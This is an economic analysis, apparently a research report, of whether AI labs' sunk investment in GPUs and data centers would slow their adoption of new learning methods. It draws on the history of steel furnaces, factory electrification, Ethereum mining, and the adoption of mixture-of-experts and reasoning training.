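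Some steelmakers kept their old furnaces after adopting the new process. *Intra-plant diffusion of new technology* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2012) found that large plants tended to adopt oxygen furnaces earlier than small ones but kept their open hearths longer. One reason, according to *Productivity, Capital Utilization, and Intra-firm Diffusion* (Nakamura and Ohashi, 2007), is that the old furnaces could respond better to changes in demand. It makes sense for an owner to keep old equipment for busy periods, even though this makes the industry's average technology look outdated.

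### How much growth explains

Japan needed many new furnaces because its steel output rose from 25 million to 100 million tons a year between 1960 and 1970, according to Advanced Materials & Processes (2016). If oxygen furnaces had made all the added steel and no old furnace had closed, oxygen furnaces would have made at least 75 percent of Japan's steel in 1970. Their actual share was 79 percent. Growth could therefore account for nearly all of Japan's lead, even if its steelmakers were no more willing than others to scrap old plant.

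US steel output rose only from about 117 million tons in 1955 to 150 million in 1973. If oxygen furnaces had supplied only that growth, they would have made about 22 percent of the steel, but they reached about 56 percent. US firms must therefore have replaced a large number of open hearths, even if many did so late. Buzacott notes that they had expanded during the Korean War, just before the new process became available, and so had plenty of capacity for several years afterward.

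Tarr tried to allow for growth by dividing the increase in each country's oxygen-furnace output by the increase in its total steel output. A country that used oxygen furnaces for all its expansion and replaced nothing would score 100. The United States scored 132 for 1956–64, compared with 61 for Japan, and had the highest score of the 28 countries in both periods he studied. His conclusion that US managers had made efficient decisions goes too far, because replacing old furnaces raises the score, and slow growth magnifies the effect. A country could build unnecessary open hearths in 1958, replace other furnaces in 1963 and still score well. The index is good evidence that US firms did not simply refuse to replace old plant, but it does not show that Bethlehem was right to build what it did.

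### Factories that had to be rebuilt for electricity

Steelmakers could sometimes fit a new furnace into an existing works. Algoma saved money by putting its first oxygen furnaces in an old building. But factory owners often needed a different building to get the full benefit of electric motors, as the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power companies opened their first central stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and did not supply half until around 1920.

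In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories several stories high to keep machines close to the engine, and strong enough to hold the shafts. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and kept everything else, which brought limited savings. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

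Rebuilding a serviceable factory to get the gains from electric motors was often unprofitable, so expanding industries that needed new factories tended to benefit first. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in US manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

David's critics question how general this pattern is. Jack Triplett argued in 1999 that the price of computing had fallen far faster than the price of electric power, which made electrification a poor guide to how long computers would take to raise productivity. Cristiano Ristuccia and Solomos Solomou compared five countries in 2014 and found no general productivity boost from electrifying manufacturing. These objections weaken the claim that every major technology follows the same slow course, but they weaken David's explanation of why owners waited to rebuild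 much less. That explanation would apply to a data center only if a new method needed a very different building.

### Relining a blast furnace

Steelmakers today face another choice between old and new plant because of carbon emissions. Blast furnaces run mostly on coke, which is made from coal. Their heat-resistant lining wears out after roughly 15 to 20 years, and replacing it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The think tank Agora Industry estimated in 2021 that 71 percent of the world's coal-based blast-furnace capacity would need this reinvestment before 2030. Instead of relining a furnace, an owner could make iron with hydrogen or natural gas, or melt scrap in an electric furnace.

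Under the replacement rule, relining is more like building a furnace than keeping one, because the owner has not yet paid for the new lining. The owner keeps the rest of the works, though, so relining is still much cheaper than starting again. Once installed, the lining becomes a sunk cost too, and the furnace may be worth running for another 15 years or more.

Steelmakers that were offered public money to replace old plant have made different choices. Tata Steel closed its last blast furnace at Port Talbot in Wales in 2024 and planned to replace it with an electric furnace, with £500 million from the British government. In June 2025, ArcelorMittal cited energy costs and weak demand when it abandoned plans to convert two German sites to low-carbon production, despite an offer of €1.3 billion in public money. A company with no old furnaces might have made the same decision, since hydrogen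 costs more than coal and much of the benefit of lower emissions goes to other people. An AI laboratory would keep more of the benefit of a better learning method, so slow progress on low-carbon steel is weak evidence that AI companies would be slow to switch.

### What carries over to AI

The oxygen furnace most resembles a learning method that fits GPUs poorly. If such a method appeared, laboratories' continued use of the GPUs they owned would not show that sunk costs had distorted their judgment, since Stelco and the Japanese steelmakers had sound reasons for keeping old furnaces. New orders would be more informative. A laboratory that kept ordering GPUs years after a rival had shown that other chips were better would be repeating Bethlehem's decision of 1958. It would need a justification at least as strong as Bethlehem's, which was that the oxygen vessels were small and the process was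 unproven.

Those excuses could also be valid in AI. The first chips for a new method might be scarce or limited to small clusters, so they would suit a small laboratory before a large one. Buzacott argues that if one management had controlled both Dofasco and Stelco in 1953, its best choice would have been to expand Stelco's open hearths, and nobody in Canada would have tried the new process that year. An industry with many laboratories of different sizes is therefore more likely to include one for which an unfamiliar method makes sense.

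Owners of old equipment can also borrow part of a new idea, as Stelco did when it blew oxygen into its open hearths. A laboratory might similarly adapt the most useful part of a brain-like method to run on GPUs, which could be very profitable and also delay the full switch.

The electric furnace, which melts scrap and does not need a blast furnace, is a closer parallel to a low-compute method. It allowed small companies to enter the industry with relatively little capital. Electric furnaces made 18 percent of US steel in 1973, overtook oxygen furnaces in 2002 and reached 67 percent in 2018. The owners of large integrated works could not keep the new companies out, but lost market share to them only over decades.

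The greatest difference between steel and AI is speed. Bethlehem's oldest open hearths ran for 40 years, while companies expect a server to last about six years. A three-year dip in productivity like the one in Japan would last half the life of a server, so laboratories would have to learn a new method much faster than Japan's steelmakers did for a switch to be worthwhile. Compute also grows much faster than steel output ever did. If firms scrapped nothing but put all new capacity into a new method, that method would account for half of total capacity in about 50 years at the US steel industry's growth rate from 1955 to 1973, five years at Japan's in the 1960s, and nine months if compute grows 2.5-fold a year.

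That difference depends on the AI boom continuing. If compute grew only as fast as Japanese steel output did in the 1960s, laboratories would have to decide, much as steelmakers did, how long to keep using equipment they would no longer buy.

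## Which parts of an AI data center survive a change of algorithm

An AI company whose chips became outdated would keep its land, buildings and electricity supply, just as a steelmaker that replaced its furnaces kept the rest of its works. Its losses would depend on how much of its money had gone into the chips, how fast they were already losing value, and how well the rest of the site suited their replacements.

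### What a one-gigawatt site costs

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. The research firm Bernstein estimated $35 billion in late 2025. The cost shares below come from Bernstein's breakdown, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

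| Component | Share of cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | 39% | 5–6 years |
| Networking | 13% | 5–6 years |
| CPUs and storage | about 4% | 5–6 years |
| Generators, transformers and backup power units | about 15% | 10–15 years for backup units, 30 or more for transformers |
| Cooling | about 4% | 15–20 years |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | about 14% | 15–20 years |
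| Land, shell and everything else | about 11% | up to 40 years for buildings; land does not wear out |

The shares in the last two rows are what remains after subtracting the other items from Bernstein's totals. The lifetimes for computing equipment are those companies use in their accounts, and the lifetimes for power and cooling equipment are typical engineering estimates.

Newer sites cost more, but the split of costs is similar. Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's 2026 Vera Rubin systems to cost $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The 3,557 racks, at about $9.1 million each, make up 69 percent of that. A Morgan Stanley estimate reported by Tom's Hardware puts memory at about a quarter of a rack's price, which would be roughly $7 billion per gigawatt. An owner could salvage some of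 this memory, because 54 of a rack's 75 terabytes are in removable modules next to the CPUs, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher*. The faster memory is part of the GPU package, so it would be kept or scrapped with the GPU.

Chips also dominate the yearly cost, because their price has to be recovered sooner. In its model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI sets the yearly cost at 24 percent of the price of servers and networks and 13 percent of the price of the facility, including a return for investors. For the $38 billion site, that comes to about $6.2 billion a year for servers and networks and $1.6 billion for the facility.

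### Power contracts and grid connections

Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, but getting it quickly is difficult. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that a one-gigawatt site uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $590 million at the average US industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) puts the cost of power from natural gas for a site with 500,000 GPUs at 14.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, or between 10.4 and 18.5 cents depending on the price of gas. At 14.3 cents, the one-gigawatt site's electricity would cost about $420 million more a year. A company willing to pay that to avoid waiting for the grid would presumably also pay a lot for a site that already had a connection. In 2024, Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned that connecting large new data centers could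 take up to seven years.

A power contract can lose its value more suddenly than a grid connection. Under rules that Ohio approved in 2025 for the utility AEP Ohio, large new data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they request, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to restart. Such contracts are worth having while electricity is scarce, but if a low-compute method left a site half empty, its owner would have to resell the power or pay for electricity it did not need.

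### How long accelerators last

Companies spread the price of a server over its expected life, so assuming a longer life lowers each year's costs and raises reported profit. Amazon raised its assumed server life from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet adopted six in 2023, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026).

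In January 2025, two of the largest buyers changed the useful life of their servers in opposite directions. Meta lengthened it to 5.5 years for most of its servers, which cut its depreciation that year by $2.92 billion (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, citing Meta's annual report). Amazon shortened it from six years to five for some of its servers, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year (Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*). Amazon had raised it from five years to six only a year earlier (Behind the Balance Sheet).

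Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the longer depreciation lives are misleading. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports his estimate that the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He argues that Nvidia releases a better chip every 12 to 18 months, which makes older ones less valuable even if they still work.

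Older GPUs generally still work. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a University of Illinois cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its A100 GPUs a year and 0.82 percent of its newer H100s. Cloud companies have retired older models after seven to nine years. The common claim that heavily used GPUs last only one to three years comes from a single post quoting an unnamed Alphabet engineer, according to Zeoli.

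Rents fall faster. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour in mid-2023, and one-year contracts bottomed out at $1.70 in October 2025. Prices then recovered. In October 2026, customers were paying about $2.74 an hour, although the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02–1.58 an hour and costs its owner about $0.40 an hour to run, by Zeoli's figures.

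Resale prices show a similar pattern. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 128-GPU cluster built entirely from used parts and tracks the prices of two GPU models. One version of the A100, launched at $12,000 in May 2020, sold for about $1,900 in March 2026. Six-year straight-line depreciation would have left it with a book value of about $330, so the six-year assumption was conservative for this chip. The V100, launched at $10,000 in 2018, sold for $60. It could still run a large language model, but it used much more electricity per token than current chips.

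Burry replies that high rents reflect shortages of memory and power, which limit the supply of newer chips. He expects old chips to lose value once the shortages ease, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*. He compares GPU owners with the leasing companies of the late 1960s, which depreciated IBM computers over eight years, while IBM used four. The computers kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM released its next generation, and the companies' shares had fallen by about 80 percent by 1970. Duprey reports that Nvidia expects supply to remain tight until at least early 2028, though Nvidia has an interest in buyers believing this.

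The evidence so far favors a useful life of about six years for accelerators, at least while chips are scarce. But it is weak evidence of what they would be worth after a change of algorithm, because today's rents depend on demand for today's models. If a new method ran poorly on GPUs and made those models unattractive, rents would fall for new and old GPUs alike. Rajgopal (2026) also warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that specialized equipment can be worth far less to a buyer than to its owner, because nobody else needs it.

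Owners who bought early may have less to lose than their accounts show. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. It paid for itself in about 17 months. A buyer who paid the same price just before rents fell would have taken much longer to recover it.

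### How specialized the chips are

An accelerator's most specialized parts are its matrix units, circuits that do little except multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the results. They give an H100 a top speed of about 990 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Its programmable cores, which can run almost any parallel calculation, reach about 67 trillion with 32-bit numbers. A method that could not use the matrix units would still run, but at less than a tenth of the chip's top speed. If nothing else slowed it down, it would have to use about one-fifteenth as many operations as a transformer to train in the same time.

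Chip designers have been specializing further. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, performs only about 1.3 trillion operations a second on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations use, compared with about 37 trillion for the earlier B200. Nvidia says it designed Rubin's computing, network, power and cooling systems together, and some start-ups have even designed chips that run only transformers. Features can be less specialized than their names suggest, though. Rubin's "Transformer Engine" mainly manages low-precision number formats, which any method based on matrix multiplication could use.

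Low-precision number formats save memory and time but can lose small changes. In a common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125, so adding 0.01 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. A method that learned through many tiny adjustments would need some way to accumulate them, such as the more precise copy of the weights that much of today's training keeps.

Many local learning rules adjust the weight of each connection according to the activity at its two ends. If a system learns from thousands of examples at once, these adjustments add up to a matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. But when it learns from one experience at a time, as an animal does, the chip has to fetch and rewrite each weight to do only one or two operations with it. Training many simulated animals together would help only if they shared the same weights.

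Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, could also make a continually learning system expensive to sell. Today, a company can load a model's weights once and use them to answer many customers together. If every customer's copy learned separately, the chip would have to read a different set of weights for each, and bandwidth would matter more than arithmetic speed. Newer chips have more bandwidth. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory and can read up to 22 terabytes a second. It could therefore hold the 100 gigabytes that Steven Byrnes gives as an upper limit for what a human brain stores, and read all of it up to about 220 times a second.

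Spiking networks gain little from a GPU's matrix units, which can skip zeros only in a fixed pattern of two in every four values. The GPU's programmable cores can handle irregular firing, but memory still limits their performance.

Not all brain-inspired designs have these features. Seol proposes a system of modules modelled on different brain regions, including a convolutional network for vision and a transformer for memory. GPUs already run both well. The other modules might run more slowly, but a design like this could probably start out on existing clusters.

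### What each part would be worth

| Component | Compatible method | Ill-fitting method | Low-compute method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Keeps its value | Keeps its value, because new chips need sites too | Keeps its value for other uses, though perhaps not at AI prices |
| Grid connection and substations | Keep their value | Keep their value and let the owner install new chips sooner | Keep their value if other large users want the power |
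| Power contracts | Keep their value | The owner may pay for unused power until new chips arrive | May become a burden if running models does not fill the site |
| Shell | Keeps its value | Mostly keeps its value, after changes to the layout | Depends on demand for running models |
| Cooling | Keeps its value | May be too powerful or of the wrong type | Depends on demand for running models |
| Networking | Keeps its value | Cables and standard switches are reusable; links built into GPU racks are not | Loses its use in training; may still help to run large models |
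| Accelerators and memory | Keep their value, or gain if they become more productive | Lose most of it once customers abandon the old models | Keep it only if they run the finished system well and demand is high enough |

To estimate the losses, take Epoch AI's $38 billion site and assume the following:

1. Servers and networks lose value evenly over six years. The rest of the site does so over 20 years, although land lasts longer.
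2. An ill-fitting method destroys 75 percent of the remaining value of servers and networks, which can still run old models for a while, and 20 percent of the rest.
3. A low-compute method that leaves the site with no AI work destroys all the remaining value of servers and networks, and half of the rest.
4. A site that stays fully busy at the same prices loses nothing.

The loss rates are guesses. After two years, the servers have four-sixths of their life left and the rest of the site has 18 of its 20 years. The loss from an ill-fitting method, as a share of the original cost, is then

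(26 × 4/6 × 0.75 + 12 × 18/20 × 0.2) ÷ 38 ≈ 40 percent

| Share of original cost at risk | New | Two years old | Four years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible method | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ill-fitting method | 58% | 40% | 22% |
| Ill-fitting method, if servers last only three years | 58% | 23% | 5% |
| Low-compute method, site stays busy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Low-compute method, no AI work left | 84% | 60% | 35% |

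If Burry is right that chips lose value quickly, a change of algorithm would strand less capital, because much of the chips' value would already be gone. A two-year-old site would have 23 percent of its cost at risk instead of 40 percent. The first two columns matter most now because so much of the industry's equipment is new.

### What happened when Ethereum ended mining

A change of algorithm has already eliminated the work of one large group of GPU owners, Ethereum miners. Ethereum is a network that keeps a shared record of payments in its own currency, ether. Until September 15, 2022, it relied on mining, in which computers raced to solve numerical puzzles and the winners received new ether. It then switched to proof of stake, in which owners of ether put down a deposit and their ordinary computers take turns adding to the record. The network's electricity use fell by more than 99.9 percent.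 For miners, this was an extreme version of the low-compute case, because Ethereum stopped paying for their calculations altogether.

Miners had invested heavily but could not prevent Ethereum's switch away from mining. Some of them kept running a mined version of the network, EthereumPoW, but its coin was soon worth less than 1 percent of the price of ether. Users and the companies that issued dollar-linked currencies on Ethereum had moved to the new version. An AI company has more control than the miners did because it chooses its own training method, but it also depends on customers who can leave.

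The GPUs could mine other currencies, and many miners moved to Ethereum Classic, an older offshoot with a similar puzzle. Ethereum had been paying miners about 13,000 new ether a day, worth roughly $20 million, while Ethereum Classic paid about $0.6 million, or 3 percent as much. As miners arrived, each one's share shrank, and many could no longer cover their electricity costs.

Miners who gave up could sell their cards to gamers. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which listed at $699, sold second-hand for well over $1,000 at the start of 2022 and for roughly $500–600 that autumn. The change of algorithm caused only part of this fall. Ether had already lost more than half its value that year, and new cards had become easier to buy. Miners had also known for years that the switch was coming.

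Single-purpose chips did worse. In July 2022, Bitmain began selling the Antminer E9, an Ethereum mining machine, for about $10,000. Ten weeks later, it could mine only Ethereum Classic and a few smaller currencies. Gamers had no use for it, and it could not run AI models.

Few of the miners' GPUs were useful for training large models either, although the chips were general enough to run the computations. Most were gaming cards with little memory, and miners had connected them with slow links because mining involves almost no communication between chips. HIVE Blockchain, a Canadian company with tens of thousands of GPUs, rented out some of its better cards for AI work and renamed itself HIVE Digital Technologies in 2023. CoreWeave, which started as an Ethereum miner in 2017, grew into a major AI cloud company mostly with GPUs it bought for AI work.

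### Mining sites that became AI data centers

Most of the mining sites later converted for AI had been used to mine Bitcoin, which never changed its algorithm. Their owners converted them because AI companies would pay more for the power. In June 2024, a few months after the Bitcoin miner Core Scientific came out of bankruptcy, CoreWeave signed 12-year contracts for about 200 megawatts at its sites and agreed to fund the conversion. Core Scientific expected the contracts to bring in $3.5 billion, or about $1.5 million per megawatt a year. CoreWeave also offered to buy Core Scientific that month for about $1 billion, which the company refused. By July 2025, CoreWeave was offering about $9 billion, which Core Scientific's shareholders also rejected.

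The Helios site in Texas shows how little of a cryptocurrency mine can be worth keeping when it is converted for AI. The financial company Galaxy Digital bought the site from the struggling miner Argo Blockchain in December 2022 for $65 million, when it had about 180 megawatts of capacity. In 2025, Galaxy arranged $1.4 billion in loans and put in $350 million of its own to prepare the first 133 megawatts of computing capacity for CoreWeave. That is about $13 million per megawatt excluding GPUs, slightly more than the $12 million Epoch AI assumes for a new facility. The existing buildings apparently saved Galaxy very little, and the purchase mainly gave it land and access to power.

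A Bitcoin mine can be easier to reuse if the new chips need less cooling. IREN, another miner, replaced mining machines with air-cooled GPUs in existing buildings in British Columbia. But for a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft in November 2025, it planned to build new liquid-cooled data centers at its Texas site and buy $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment from Dell.

These conversions cast some doubt on the assumption that an ill-fitting method would destroy only 20 percent of the value of a site's land, buildings and power equipment. If the figure were 90 percent, a new site would have 80 percent of its cost at risk instead of 58 percent. But 20 percent still seems more realistic for an AI data center, which already has the backup power and heavy cooling that most mines lack. A change of method would be expensive mainly if the new chips needed a very different building or used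 so little power that much of the site's equipment was no longer needed.

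## How fast frontier labs adopted mixture-of-experts and reasoning training

Since 2023, the leading AI labs have made two large changes to their language models while keeping the same kinds of chips and buildings. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs save computation by passing each token through only part of the network. Reasoning training uses rewards to teach a model to reason at length before answering. People who expect incumbents to switch quickly can cite reasoning training, which most of OpenAI's rivals copied within six months. MoE is a better example for those who expect delay, since researchers described it in 1991 and Meta was still avoiding it in 2024.

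The leading laboratories here are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### How a mixture of experts works

An ordinary transformer is dense, which means that it uses all its weights on every token. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of the single one. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the results:

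output = sum of (router's score × expert's output) over the chosen experts

The cost of training therefore depends on the active weights, meaning those that a single token uses:

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of what Meta used to train the dense Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 still scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, 133 to 129, though the margins of error overlap. MoE accounts for only part of the reduction in compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists it as one of three innovations behind the model, along with a more compact form of attention and training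 to predict several tokens at once.

### From a vowel test to most leading laboratories

Mixture-of-experts began on a small scale. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) trained several simple networks together so that each learned to handle some of the examples, and tested the method on telling vowels apart. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) turned the mixture into a layer that engineers could insert into a larger network. Its models were recurrent networks, not transformers, and had up to 137 billion weights. On a standard language test, the model that needed the least computation beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, with 6 percent as much computation.

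Google researchers then applied the method to transformers. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a 600-billion-weight model trained to translate 100 languages into English. Training took four days on 2,048 TPU cores, or 22 core-years. The best dense model in the paper took 235.5 core-years and translated less well. Half a year later, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) described an MoE language model with 1.6 trillion weights. It needed a quarter of the training time of a large dense model on the same hardware to predict text equally well.

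Even Google continued to build both dense and MoE models after these results. In December 2021 the company described GLaM, an MoE model that beat GPT-3 on average across a range of language tasks and took a third of the energy to train. Four months later it presented PaLM, its flagship language model of 2022, which was dense.

It is unclear which MoE model first became a leading product. In mid-2023, several reports, including one by the research firm SemiAnalysis, claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but OpenAI has never confirmed this. xAI launched its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023 and revealed four months later that it was an MoE, but Grok-1 was well behind GPT-4. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, which sends each token to two of eight experts in every layer, in December 2023. It matched or beat Meta's largest Llama 2 model and GPT-3.5 on most tests,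 according to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024).

The first frontier model confirmed to use mixture-of-experts (MoE) was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released to selected developers on February 15, 2024 (Google, 2024). Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it was about as good as Google's largest previous model and needed less compute. DeepSeek followed in May 2024 with DeepSeek-V2, Alibaba in January 2025 with Qwen2.5-Max, and Meta in April 2025 with Llama 4. OpenAI's first confirmed MoE models were the gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. Anthropic has not disclosed the design of its models.

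By 2026, MoE was the usual design for large models with published weights. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, for example, is named for its 397 billion total weights and 17 billion active ones. Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 also use MoE.

### Why the delay was so long

In 2021, Fedus and his co-authors attributed the limited use of mixture-of-experts (MoE) models mainly to the success of dense models, and cited Hooker's argument that dense models owed part of that success to their fit with the available chips. They also named complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead between chips. Engineers had to solve several connected problems before MoE was practical for a large laboratory.

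Routing makes the work less regular. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between different instructions, so Shazeer and colleagues had the router switch whole networks on or off. But splitting a batch of tokens among many experts leaves each expert with few tokens:

tokens per expert = tokens in the batch × experts used per token ÷ total experts

If 8,192 tokens each go to one of 128 experts, an expert receives 64 on average. Multiplying 64 tokens by a weight matrix with 8,192 rows takes only about 126 operations per number fetched, while keeping an H100 busy takes about 600. Engineers can solve this by pooling tokens from several chips. With eight chips, each expert would receive 512 tokens, enough to keep an H100 busy.

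The router also tends to pick favorites. An expert that receives more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router chooses it more often and the others learn little. Fedus and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty to the training error:

penalty = α × N × sum over experts of (share of tokens received × average router probability)

Here *N* is the number of experts and α is a small constant, set at 0.01. With four experts and an even split, the part after α equals 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert gets everything, it equals 4. They also limited how many tokens an expert could accept from each batch. Tokens above the limit skip the layer, and unfilled places waste computation.

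*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the penalty can make the model worse, because training has to balance it against predicting text well. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method, which raises the scores of neglected experts and lowers those of overloaded ones during training. These adjustments affect only which experts the router chooses. DeepSeek kept a small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

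An MoE model does less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size but needs as much memory. Llama 4 Maverick uses 17 billion weights per token, but all 400 billion have to be in memory, so Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) recommends running it on a server with eight H100s. A dense model with 17 billion weights would fit on one H100. Because the experts are on different chips, tokens also have to be sent to them and back at every MoE layer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the software DeepSeek wrote to handle this traffic.

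Training could also fail altogether. When Fedus and his co-authors used 16-bit numbers throughout, one of their models broke down early in training. They fixed this by using 32-bit numbers to calculate the router's choices. Their most computationally demanding model was still sometimes unstable. It also scored slightly below its dense counterpart on a set of language-understanding tasks, though it had trained on only about half as much text.

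In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta said it had chosen a dense design for its largest model, instead of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) one, "to maximize training stability." The training run occupied up to 16,384 GPUs for about ten weeks. At roughly $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by DeepSeek's published costs, a failed run would have wasted more than $50 million. Nine months later Meta introduced its first MoE models because, it said, they are better than dense ones for the same training budget.

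None of these problems required Meta or Google to write off chips. Google did more than any other company to develop MoE, and it owned a very large number of TPUs. The delay fits the hardware lottery better than it fits a reluctance to strand assets. Engineers had to make MoE's irregular computation behave like large, dense matrix multiplications, and dense models kept improving in the meantime.

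### How reasoning training works

Reasoning training starts with a pretrained language model. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose solution can be checked, such as a math question or a programming task with tests. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. With enough training, the model learns to break problems into steps, check its work, and try another approach when one isn't working.

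Researchers at Stanford and Google published an early version of reasoning training in March 2022. Their method, STaR, repeatedly trains a model on its own explanations that led to correct answers. Two and a half years later, on September 12, 2024, OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model. On some tests, it scored far higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
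|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among human competitors) | 11th | 62nd | 89th |

The figures come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which elsewhere also gives GPT-4o's score on the mathematics exam as 12 percent. The improvement was uneven. People did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar visual puzzles, reported only modest scores.

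### How quickly rivals responded

| Laboratory | First public reasoning model | Date | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 14 weeks |
| xAI | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | 5 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 5½ months |
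| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 19 months |

Several of these were previews. DeepSeek's first attempt scored 52.5 percent on the mathematics exam, against 44.6 percent for o1-preview, but did worse on science questions and some coding tasks, according to *Reasoning Revealed*. The full DeepSeek-R1 followed on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after o1-preview. DeepSeek published the model's weights and training method, which made the technique much easier to copy and briefly alarmed investors in chip companies. By the end of 2025, most new language models reasoned by default, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*.

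Labs could move this fast partly because they could build on existing models and use the same type of hardware. DeepSeek built R1 from the V3 model it had released 25 days earlier and trained it on the same type of GPU, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since revised). Labs had also started before September 2024. Press reports about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI appeared in November 2023, and in February 2024 DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek had therefore probably been working on the problem for much longer than the ten weeks it took to finish and release a model.

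Meta was the exception, adopting reasoning training late. Its Llama 3 paper had rejected both MoE and complex reinforcement learning because they tend to be less stable and harder to scale. In April 2025, heise online's *Llama 4* reported that a reasoning version would arrive soon, but Meta's first competitive reasoning model came a year later. Meta also never released Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, which *llama 4* attributes to poor performance. Meta had an enormous number of GPUs, all able to do reasoning training, so the risk of stranding them cannot explain the delay. Technical and organizational problems are more likely causes.

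### What reasoning training added

The frontier score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The gap probably overstates the effect of reasoning training, because after 2024 laboratories put their best pretraining, data and engineering into reasoning models.

DeepSeek's two models allow a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. Models without reasoning training take more than a year to improve by 6.6 points, but DeepSeek released R1 less than a month after V3. A laboratory that can gain this much with its existing machines has little reason to delay adopting reasoning training.

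### Two clocks

| Event | Mixture of experts | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | 1991 | March 2022 |
| First convincing result at scale | January 2017 (recurrent network) or June 2020 (transformer) | September 2024 |
| First frontier product | February 2024, or March 2023 if the reports about GPT-4 are right | September 2024 |
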